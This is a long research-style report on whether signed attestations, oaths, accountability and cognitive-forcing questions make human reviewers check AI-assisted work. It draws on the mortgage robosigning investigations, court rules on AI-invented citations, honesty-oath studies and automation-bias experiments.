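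In 2010, reports emerged that mortgage company employees were signing thousands of affidavits without reading them, a practice that became known as robosigning. The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG) investigated the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages, using sworn testimony, interviews, personnel records and samples of files. The companies obstructed some of this work, and their lawyers or managers sat in on many of the interviews. If anything, their presence makes admissions by employees that they hadn't read the files more credible, since the employees had good reason to say they had.

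The head of a foreclosure team at Ally testified to signing 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month without looking at the supporting documents, according to HUD OIG's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Signing 400 in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each.

Wells Fargo's signers reported signing up to 600 documents a day, according to HUD OIG's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Of the 22 signers investigators interviewed, most had checked only that their own name was typed correctly, and many had not read the affidavits. Some held the title "vice president of loan documentation", which came with no duty except signing, and one of them had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

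Signers at Wells Fargo told managers that the workload was too heavy, and several objected to swearing that they had verified what they had not. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the turnaround from between five and seven days to one or two. Signers were told by email that documents would arrive by nine and had to be signed by noon, and were encouraged to set aside half an hour a day for the task. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, so half an hour would allow less than 18 seconds for each.

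One middle manager then had the team read and verify every affidavit before signing it, planning to do this for two weeks to show how many staff the work required. Within a few days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed, stopped the study and told the team to go back to signing without reading. The team could not meet its deadlines while doing the checking that the affidavits described.

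According to HUD OIG's *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the supervisors who signed affidavits at JPMorgan Chase looked for blanks and confirmed that they had authority to sign, but did not recheck the amounts. The staff who prepared the affidavits had a daily target of 40, and five of them reported preparing 70 or more. One said that she took her affidavits to whichever supervisors signed quickest. A supervisor who read each file would presumably have received fewer affidavits. At Wells Fargo, too, the few signers who verified the data had signed very few affidavits. At both companies, then, the people who checked least signed most of the affidavits.

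State law required a notary to administer the oath, but notaries at Chase had been stamping affidavits they had not seen signed. From September 2009, Chase sat supervisors and notaries at the same table so that the notaries could see the signing. The supervisors still did not check the figures. Bank of America's notaries worked under a production target. One told investigators that the bank expected 75 to 80 documents an hour and evaluated him on it, according to HUD OIG's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012).

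Investigators asked Chase to support the amounts in 36 of the unread affidavits. Chase could produce records for only four, and three of those four affidavits were inaccurate. The missing records are weaker evidence of error than they seem, because Chase's software had overwritten account histories when it applied claim payments. The Federal Reserve and three other US regulators examined about 2,800 files at 14 companies and found less serious problems. Signers often had not checked the documents, but the borrowers were seriously behind with their payments. Fee errors were not widespread, and companies undercharged as often as they overcharged.

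Most of the borrowers did owe the money, so an employee who signed everything would usually have sworn to a debt that existed. The invented insurer's lazy reviewer, whose ticks are 98% true, is therefore realistic. The regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Some borrowers were on active military service and had legal protection, some had just filed for bankruptcy, and some had qualified for a trial reduction in their payments. Signers who never looked could not pick out these cases. The regulators could not estimate the total number of such foreclosures because they had sampled few files and had not examined full payment histories.

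The five companies agreed in 2012 to a $25 billion settlement that required signers to review reliable evidence of the default and banned volume-based pay where it encouraged haste. The pay restriction seems more promising than the review requirement, since the affidavits had always stated that the signer had reviewed the account.

The training that Wells Fargo began in October 2010 did not fully satisfy HUD OIG either. Signers now compared the affidavit with a screen of compiled figures instead of the underlying account records, so they would not have caught an error in those figures. An insurer would create the same weakness if it let reviewers check an AI-drafted letter against an AI-written summary of the claim.

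### Certificates for AI-assisted court filings

Lawyers who use AI to write briefs sometimes submit citations to cases that do not exist, because language models can invent them. Several US courts now require the person who files a document to vouch for its citations:

- The federal appeals court in Denver, the Tenth Circuit, posted a rule on 20 November 2026, as reported by Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can strike a document that breaks the rule, decide the appeal against the party or impose a fine.
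- Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules on 28 May 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*. As UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the amendment, filers must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".
- Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify independently all citations and evidence that generative AI produced, and they threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

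Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal trial court already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Every lawyer who signed a brief with invented cases in those courts had therefore given this general assurance. The newer certificate rules add a specific question, which a filer can answer by looking up each case.

The best-known count of failures is a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the database omits any invented citation that nobody noticed or that a judge did not write about. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* and Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reported its size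 at other dates:

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| April 2026 | more than 1,300 |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184, of which 1,492 in the US |

Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen a decrease in 2026 and credits greater awareness and better models. The totals don't fit easily with a large fall. The database grew by about 160 decisions a month up to late May and about 150 a month from then until October. It added nearly 1,500 in all, while only about 640 of the decisions listed at the end of 2025 were from 2025. Some of the additions may be older decisions that took time to find, and a decision can come months after the filing.

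We can't tell from these numbers whether certificates work. The database does not record which courts required one, and the number of AI-assisted filings, the quality of the models and the alertness of judges have all changed since 2023. A fair test would be to run the same citation checker over all filings in courts with and without a certificate, before and after the rule began. The Tenth Circuit's rule is a good opportunity for this test, because Henderson describes it as unprecedented for a federal appeals court, and the other circuits could serve as a comparison.

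Certificates may have a limited effect. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a copy of the database from late May 2026, 30 involved people without a lawyer. Some of them may not know how to look up a case, and they won't learn how by signing a certificate. Lawyers know how, but they don't always have time. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer on the team said the filing had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for it, and the judge fined only the other two.

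The certificates also work better for some errors than others. A filer can quickly check whether a case exists, but many entries in the database concern real cases that the filer misdescribed, and detecting that requires reading the case. Using another AI tool to read it risks further errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

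### Which sign-offs came with real checking

The operating rooms, wards, banks and courts differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. Legal force, at least, does not explain the different results, because the bank employees swore an oath, about the strongest form of attestation, and still signed without reading. Experiments on accountability are needed to test whether signing makes a person more careful when other conditions stay the same.

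The work required to answer seems to matter more. A surgical team that reads out a patient's name and compares it with the wristband has done the check by the time it answers. But someone who had never seen the account could complete the bank's form, and someone who had only heard the dose could complete the nurses' form. Speaking aloud doesn't guarantee a proper check, as the inattentive teams in Colorado show, but it lets colleagues see when a team skips an item.

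Careful signers also need an employer that accepts the delay. In the eight-hospital trial, managers backed the checklist and a local investigator led its introduction. Wells Fargo's managers learned from an employee's study what real checking would take, and chose to keep the deadline. In 2008 Chase closed the division that reviewed the quality of its affidavits, so for two years nobody inside the company independently checked them for accuracy. Invented citations are easier to detect, because the opposing lawyer and the judge can both look them up. But they do so after the filing, which may explain why the risk of exposure has not stopped lawyers from submitting invented citations.

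Some of the best results came when staff wanted an answer from the check or had helped design it. Nurses who chose to double-check made fewer errors, and the children's hospital that raised adherence to 96% had let its staff adapt the checklist. Neither result proves that choice was the cause, but both suggest that an organisation that finds poor checking should look at the form and the workload before adding a more sternly worded declaration.

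Of the insurer's five boxes, "the amount is correct" is most like the foreclosure affidavit, because the figure is already in the letter and no colleague will notice if the reviewer doesn't open the file. It is also a primed check, because the reviewer sees the AI's answer before looking for the right one. A field where the reviewer entered the invoice total, the excess and the amount owed before seeing the letter would be closer to the second nurse's independent check.

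## Whether signing a statement makes people more careful

Bank employees swore to foreclosure affidavits they had not read, but they also had more affidavits than anyone could check, so we can't tell from their case what effect the oath had. The invented insurer could isolate the effect of a signature by giving all its reviewers the same five boxes and the same queue, and having a random half also sign a line saying that they have reviewed the letter carefully and take responsibility for it. If the gap between catch rate and false-alarm rate were wider for the signers, the signature would be the likely cause.

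The argument that it would widen the gap rests on four assumptions:

1. The reviewer reads the statement.
2. The reviewer feels bound by it.
3. The reviewer expects somebody to check whether it is true.
4. The reviewer is able to do better.

Reviewers may be careful because they feel bound by the statement or because they expect someone to check their work, and either motive can partly make up for the lack of the other. A conscientious person may keep a promise that nobody will ever check, while fear of a check may make a cynical person work carefully without having read the promise. Nothing can replace the ability to find errors, and signing a declaration won't help reviewers spot a wrong amount if they lack the invoice or the time. Using the AI may also weaken that ability. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a commentary on the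 author's own research, reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Reviewers will also probably stop reading the statement, because at 120 letters a day each of them would sign the same sentence more than 25,000 times a year.

### The retracted study of signing first

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. They proposed that signing first brings ethics to mind before people have a chance to lie. In one of their laboratory experiments, 101 people solved number puzzles for a dollar each and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. The declaration covered care as well as honesty, since signers stated that they had "carefully examined this return". Shu and her colleagues reported that 79% of those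 who signed at the bottom exaggerated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. They also reported a field experiment with 13,488 policies at a car insurer, in which customers who signed first admitted to driving about 10% more miles.

Governments began to redesign forms because of this result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new studies with 5,794 participants, including a repeat of the puzzle experiment with 1,235. All five original authors took part. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of the studies. The team also noticed that the two groups of car-insurance customers had odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

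In 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, concluded that somebody had fabricated the mileage figures in the insurance data with a random number generator. Real drivers cluster around a typical mileage, but in this file as many people had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the paper. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), the bloggers presented evidence that somebody else had tampered with the puzzle experiment by moving participants' results from one group to another.

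An organisation therefore has no reason to expect more honesty from moving the signature line to the top. But most of these studies compared two places to sign, and the insurer wants to know whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues say they do not have enough evidence to answer that.

Small experiments mostly suggest that signing a statement makes people more honest. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form over-reported their scores, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more signer had over-reported. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, participants were offered an oath to sign before a game in which they could deceive a partner, and dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, a borderline result. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*,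 a series of studies, found a small reduction in dishonesty overall, although in one study the oath made people more dishonest.

### Which oaths reduced lying

The largest test compared 21 oaths with no oath at all. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a sorting task and then reported their income. The researchers taxed the reported income at 35% and told participants that the tax would go to the Red Cross. People could under-report without any penalty. These are some of the results:

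| Oath | Average share of income declared | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to "provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus "misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a reminder that lying costs the Red Cross money | 88.5% | 22.2% |
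| Plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Promise sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain promise, made to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths, not including the plain promise, did significantly better than no oath after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The better oaths tended to name the act in question or state the rule, while appeals to honour, character and trust had no credible effect. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American, in *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, that subtle hints are not enough and that being clear helps.

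The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. After the same correction, no oath did significantly better than the plain promise, so the study supports oaths in general more firmly than it supports any one wording. The 34 behavioural scientists and economists from the project who forecast the results could also barely predict which oaths would do best, so an insurer whose lawyers and managers choose a declaration by debating it should not expect to do better.

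Zickfeld and colleagues also varied how and when people took the oath. Retyping it instead of ticking a box made little difference on average, but with the most effective oath, retyping raised the share of income declared from 86.9% to 92.4%. Taking the oath immediately before reporting, rather than before the sorting task, raised the average share from 85.0% to 87.4%. Both results fit the idea that a statement works only if people read it and have it in mind. But participants took one oath once, and reviewers would be unlikely to keep retyping a sentence 120 times a day.

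### Lying is not the same as carelessness

Participants in the tax game already knew what they had earned, so telling the truth took no effort. A reviewer has to open the claim file to know whether an amount is correct. An oath might make the reviewer unwilling to tick the box without looking, but the reviewer might equally take a quick glance and sincerely believe it was a careful review.

One experiment measured lying and skipped work separately. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* asked online workers to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads, with more pay for more heads. Some answered too quickly to have flipped the coin ten times, which is very close to a reviewer ticking a box without opening the file. Workers who first swore to tell the truth told roughly a quarter fewer big lies, but they were no less likely to skip the flipping. This is a single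 study of anonymous workers, and their oath concerned truthfulness, not effort. Even so, it is a reason not to treat results on honesty as results on care.

In the 1970s, survey researcher Charles Cannell and colleagues at the University of Michigan had some respondents in health interviews sign an agreement to work at giving accurate and complete answers. Those respondents gave more precise dates for events such as doctor visits, and more of them consulted their own records. In *Respondent Commitment* (2022), Hibben, Felderer and Conrad adapted the agreement for an online survey about employment and also found some improvement in answer quality.

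These results are more encouraging for the insurer than anything in the research on cheating, because looking something up is the step its reviewers are tempted to skip. But the conditions were favourable. Cannell's respondents made one agreement, with an interviewer sitting in front of them, and then answered questions about their own lives. We don't know whether the agreement would still affect them at their hundredth interview of the week, which is closer to the situation of a reviewer with a queue.

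### When having to justify a judgement improves it

Researchers use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to someone. A signature may create that expectation, but it may not if nobody follows up on it. A supervisor who asks questions may also create it.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that only special kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Before they form an opinion, people need to learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. They should also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and is interested in how they reached their judgement. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

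This is because people can prepare for an audience in easier ways than by thinking. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model in which people who know the audience's view move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for arguments to defend their position. People think in more complex ways when they have neither a known view to adopt nor an earlier one to defend. An ordinary sign-off seldom meets those conditions. The insurer's reviewers know that their manager wants the letters sent, and they see the AI's answer before they have formed a view of their own. *Do the Right Thing* found a similar effect in advertising agencies, where accountability could lead staff to stress the information their colleagues would accept over the most accurate information.

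Accountability can nevertheless reduce automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how strong the bias can be. Students monitored simulated flights, some with a computer aid that they knew was imperfect and that was right 94% of the time. When the aid failed to announce six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, against 0.2 for students without it. When it gave six wrong instructions that contradicted gauges the students knew to be accurate, they followed about four. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that students doing a similar task made fewer of these errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

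Imposing accountability on professional airline pilots in a simulator, however, had no significant effect (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation bias*). Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did better, and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern. But pilots who feel accountable may simply be more careful, so this does not show that an employer can produce the feeling. Professional experience may leave less room for accountability to help. In a study of how people distort evidence in favour of the option they already prefer, accountability helped salespeople slightly and auditors not at all (described in INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest*, 2000).

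The experiment closest to testing an attestation is *Check the box!* (2023), in which 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The dashboard had misjudged three of the applicants. One group read that data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. Another group read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check the information. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

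The group with the statement about responsibility felt more responsible, at 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.6 in the control group, but did not check significantly more. People warned about errors opened an average of 15 detailed pages in the first task, compared with 8 in the control group and 10 in the responsibility group. Neither message led to better choices, perhaps because the task was easy and every group picked more than four of the five right applicants. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Even so, the statement made people feel more responsible without much changing how they worked, and a declaration is supposed to do both.

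### Accountability for the procedure or for the result

A supervisor at the insurer could hold reviewers accountable for their procedure by picking a signed letter at random and asking the reviewer how they arrived at the amount. Asking only whether the amount was right would hold them accountable for the result instead.

*Check the box!* cites earlier experiments in which holding people accountable for how they made decisions improved their performance, but holding them accountable for the outcome did not. This is plausible, since people can change how they work more easily than they can change the outcome. In the flight simulations, however, accountability for accuracy, which is an outcome, also helped. The students had reliable gauges beside the faulty aid, so anyone who wanted to be more accurate could see how.

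In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers warn that accountability for procedure can become bureaucratic ritual, as people spend their effort on looking rigorous. Accountability for results can punish people for what they could not have known, and it can encourage manipulation. At the food company Heinz, divisional managers earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, so managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth.

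Tetlock and Mellers add that pressure may change which errors people make without making them any better at telling good cases from bad. The insurer's reviewer, for example, catches three of six faulty letters and wrongly returns 6 of 114 sound ones. A stern declaration might lead that reviewer to catch four faulty letters but return 25 sound ones. The catch rate would rise from 50% to 67%, which would look like an improvement, but the share of sound letters returned would also rise, from 5% to 22%, so the gap between the two rates would stay at 45 points.

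A signed attestation is a weak form of accountability for procedure, because the only evidence is the signer's own word. The supervisor's question about a randomly chosen letter is stronger, because a reviewer who never opened the file will struggle to answer it. Checking the results of ordinary letters would do little to expose that reviewer, but planting faults in some letters would.

### The objection that a signature only moves the blame

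The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the human operator nearest to it can take the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator's blame protects the system. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were running.

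The objection fits the insurer well. Its reviewers work eight-hour days with four minutes for each letter, and they chose neither the AI system nor the quota. If a customer receives the wrong payment, the signature identifies the reviewer as responsible. The company might even have less reason to improve the system, because it can blame the reviewer instead.

However, research summarised in MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) found that people held a user less responsible for a racially biased decision when an AI system had contributed to it. If nobody is named as responsible, everyone involved may be able to blame somebody else, and the customer who got the wrong payment has nobody to ask.

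The best reply to Elish's objection is that having to sign also gives the reviewer grounds to refuse, whether or not signing makes anyone more careful. The signers who objected at Wells Fargo could do so because the affidavit stated plainly what they were supposed to have done.

But their managers overruled them, so the reply works only if signers can act on their responsibility. A reviewer who is allowed to hold a letter back, take longer over it or report that the file is incomplete can reasonably take responsibility for checking it. Without any of these powers, the reviewer is signing for other people's decisions. The insurer could therefore have the reviewer sign that they compared the letter with the file, and have the manager who set the quota sign that 120 letters a day leaves enough time to do so.

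## Experiments that put questions to people reviewing AI output

A reviewer can sign a declaration without doing any extra work, but a question may be harder to answer carelessly if it requires some of the thinking that a proper review needs. Researchers have tested several such questions, along with delays and accuracy ratings, on people using AI advice. In most of these experiments, they controlled when the AI was wrong, so they could count how often people noticed.

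### Where cognitive forcing came from

Cognitive forcing is a step that requires a person to think before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, which used checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the usual starting point for applying cognitive forcing to AI advice. It compared cognitive forcing with simply showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance, so people went along with fewer wrong recommendations. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", roughly those who enjoy thinking hard.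 Krosnick expected such people to satisfice less anyway, so a form built on cognitive forcing may be least effective for the reviewers who are more likely to satisfice.

That paper predates ChatGPT, and its participants judged recommendations, whereas the insurer's reviewers get a page of fluent text. Researchers have since used the term "cognitive forcing" for quite different steps, including judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, waiting ten seconds, and answering questions about the AI's reasoning. These steps have had different results, so it makes little sense to ask whether cognitive forcing works in general.

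### Four versions of a review form

Ghosh and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a review form. They recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States and had each review five pieces of AI writing: a library notice, a report on user reviews of an app, a persuasive essay, tidied-up council minutes and a news summary. For each task, people saw a plan listing the steps the AI proposed to take and a draft that followed the plan. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts beforehand, so everyone reviewed the same text.

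Three of the five plans contained a planted fault, which carried over into the draft. In the app task, many users had complained in reviews that their notes did not sync and their reminders vanished. Step five of the plan was to "emphasize commonly cited positives", and the resulting report described the app as well received, with minor friction points. The report reads well, and a person has to compare it with the reviews to see what is wrong. The plan for the minutes left out an essential step, and the plan for the news summary included irrelevant ones.

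People first rated how ready the draft was to use. They then did whatever their group required, rated the draft again and wrote feedback. The researchers compared this feedback with the planted fault.

| Group | People | What they did between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No extra question | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identified what the AI had taken for granted in at least one step of the plan |
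| What if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

For example, the plan for the library notice began with an engaging sentence about the library's new services. People in the assumptions group could tick that members are more likely to read a notice with a clear, appealing opening, tick that dramatic promotional language works better in library notices, or write their own answer. GPT-4o had included the second option as a distractor. People in the what-if group answered "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and then "What happens if this step fails or changes?", to which they could reply "No impact". The researchers did not mark any of these answers right or wrong.

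Participants in the control group also had to rate the draft twice and either write feedback or state that they had none. The experiment therefore measures what a thinking question adds to a form that already has a rating and a comment box, rather than to a simple approve button.

### What the extra questions changed

Ghosh and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of faulty outputs that people accepted, which is 100% minus the catch rate. It was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. No other difference between groups was significant, including the one between the assumptions question and no extra question, which matters most to a form designer. In their summary, the researchers write that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is a stronger claim than that comparison supports.

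The false-alarm rate (called underreliance in the paper) was also lowest in the assumptions group and highest among people with no extra question, though these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the assumptions question widened the gap between the two rates by lowering false alarms as well as raising the other rate, which is what an organisation would want.

A second analysis in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the order of the groups in the main results. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for people with no extra question and 58% for the what-if group. These figures are most likely rates of mistakes rather than correct judgements, because subtracting each from 100% restores the original order. Even then, the appendix reports two incompatible results for the comparison between the assumptions question and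 no extra question, one highly significant (p = 0.002) and one far from significant (p = 0.33).

The uneven group sizes are another reason for doubt. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation and attributed the unevenness to people who left before finishing. If the groups started equal, at least 15 people, or a quarter, dropped out of the assumptions group. If the less patient people left, the results would overstate how much the question increased care. But tedious questions can't be the whole reason for the dropouts, because nearly everyone in the group with both sets of questions finished.

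People in the assumptions group were also more likely than the control group to change their rating of the draft after answering, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment for individual traits. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a changed rating is not necessarily a better one.

None of the versions made the whole task feel significantly harder, but people rated the assumptions questions as less demanding than the two sets together.

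### Why the assumptions question did better than the what-if question

Ghosh and colleagues think the question about assumptions suited the material. Each step of a plan assumes something, and a reviewer can compare that assumption with the task without imagining anything. To answer the what-if question properly, the reviewer has to imagine a change and follow its consequences through the rest of the plan, which takes more effort and is an odd way to look for a fault that is already there.

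They also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while they tried the single questions and the version with no question. One had skimmed the report on the app and did not know where to start checking it. When asked for an assumption, this person went back to a particular step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that was not in the reviews. Several people treated the what-if question as a prompt to double-check the plan's logic and never really imagined an alternative.

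Both kinds of question often prompted people to return to the source documents, including people who had barely looked at them before. Reviewers tend to skip this step, so this is the study's most encouraging observation for anyone designing a form, although a researcher was watching the participants.

The two questions differed in other ways that could explain the result just as well. GPT-4o wrote a separate assumptions question for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions all used the same template. People may have done better with the assumptions questions because these named something in front of them, in which case a fixed box that reads "What did the AI assume?" might achieve very little. The what-if question also directed people to the most critical step, which was a poor place to look for the fault in the news summary, where some steps were irrelevant.

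The group that answered both questions came second for accuracy, but did not differ significantly from any other group. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that two prompts in a row split people's attention and add effort without helping them find the basic flaw. They also say that combining questions may do harm, but the results don't show that.

People who answered both sets of questions nevertheless rated them as significantly more helpful than people who answered one set rated theirs. The paper reports that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but that difference was not significant. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. If the insurer chose a form by asking its reviewers which one helped them most, it might well choose the longest.

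### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to make people think is to have them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Huang and colleagues' protocol for accountants begins with this step, which should protect people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran an experiment with an AI that gradually became less accurate. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The researchers told participants at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers themselves so that it was right on nine of the first ten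 recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer and then heard the recording. The other half first heard the recording, classified it and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's answer, and could listen again and change their own.

Judging first did not help overall. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals the rate at which participants caught the AI's errors. Random guessing would have produced a catch rate of 50%, compared with 52% for participants who judged first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

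The change across the blocks differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied so widely that the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. In that block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the effect of the AI's errors can't be separated from the effect of the mismatch. These results are not enough to conclude that judging first does harm, but they give good reason to doubt that it is a dependable safeguard.

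Among participants who judged first, unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly, even in the last block, so neither tiredness nor the mismatched pictures had stopped them from hearing what was there. They were right more often before seeing the AI's answer than after. Their confidence in their first answers nevertheless fell from block to block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it.

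Two other experiments had everyone answer before seeing the AI's choice, and people in both often gave up correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people science questions with two options. People who had chosen the right option switched more than a third of the time when the AI recommended the wrong one. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked people which of two meals was better for someone with diabetes. The AI suggested the wrong meal 203 times to participants who had picked the right one, and they switched in 94 of those cases (46%). Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so people might have done even worse if they hadn't answered first.

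In the meal experiment, unsure participants had reason to switch to the AI's answer, because the AI was right 78% of the time and participants on their own only 65%. A claims reviewer with the invoice and the policy open is in a better position. After working out that the insurer owes €2,100, the reviewer can see why the letter's €2,400 is wrong and doesn't have to choose between a hunch and the AI's reputation. Judging first may therefore work better for amounts than it did for heart sounds, but none of these experiments tested it on amounts. Recording the reviewer's first figure would be worthwhile in any case, because the insurer could send every letter where it differs from the AI's to a second person, whichever figure the reviewer finally accepted.

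### Asking reviewers about their trust or confidence

Some forms include a question about how confident the reviewer is in the AI. The question is easy to answer and looks like a way to make people reflect.

Srinivasan and Thomason had people rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. To make sure that the rating itself was not influencing the results, they also ran the science questions without it:

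| | Rated their trust | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 34.8% | 37.2% |

Every difference favours the people who rated their trust, but none exceeds 2.4 percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test. Chen and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy when they asked 18 people to enter their confidence in themselves and in the AI before making a final choice of meal. One participant explained that by then "I had already made my mind up". People can rate their trust or confidence without looking at the output again, which may be why they catch few additional errors by doing so.

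The trust ratings predicted when people would accept the AI's wrong answers. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI add a reason why its answer might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8, and overreliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%. In a separate test on the science questions, making highly trusting people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced overreliance, although the pause gave them no new information.

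The timing seems to have mattered, since people who saw a reason for doubt with every answer benefited less. In one of the three settings, highly trusting people did worse than with no intervention. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining such reasons when they always appear. That would be a problem for structured attestations, which put the same questions under every output.

An insurer could not simply copy the method. Participants' trust followed the AI's record because they learned the right answer after every problem, but a claims reviewer rarely finds out whether a letter was correct. The insurer would also have to keep asking reviewers how much they trust the AI, since attempts to infer trust from behaviour did not work well. Reviewers who learned that a trust rating of nine triggers a ten-second wait might start answering eight to avoid it.

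### Asking reviewers about the suggestion itself

Chen and colleagues also tried questions about the substance of the decision. People first chose a meal on their own, then chose again with the AI's suggestion. Eighteen of them then saw three AI-generated questions about how the foods on the plates would affect blood sugar, and could change their choice.

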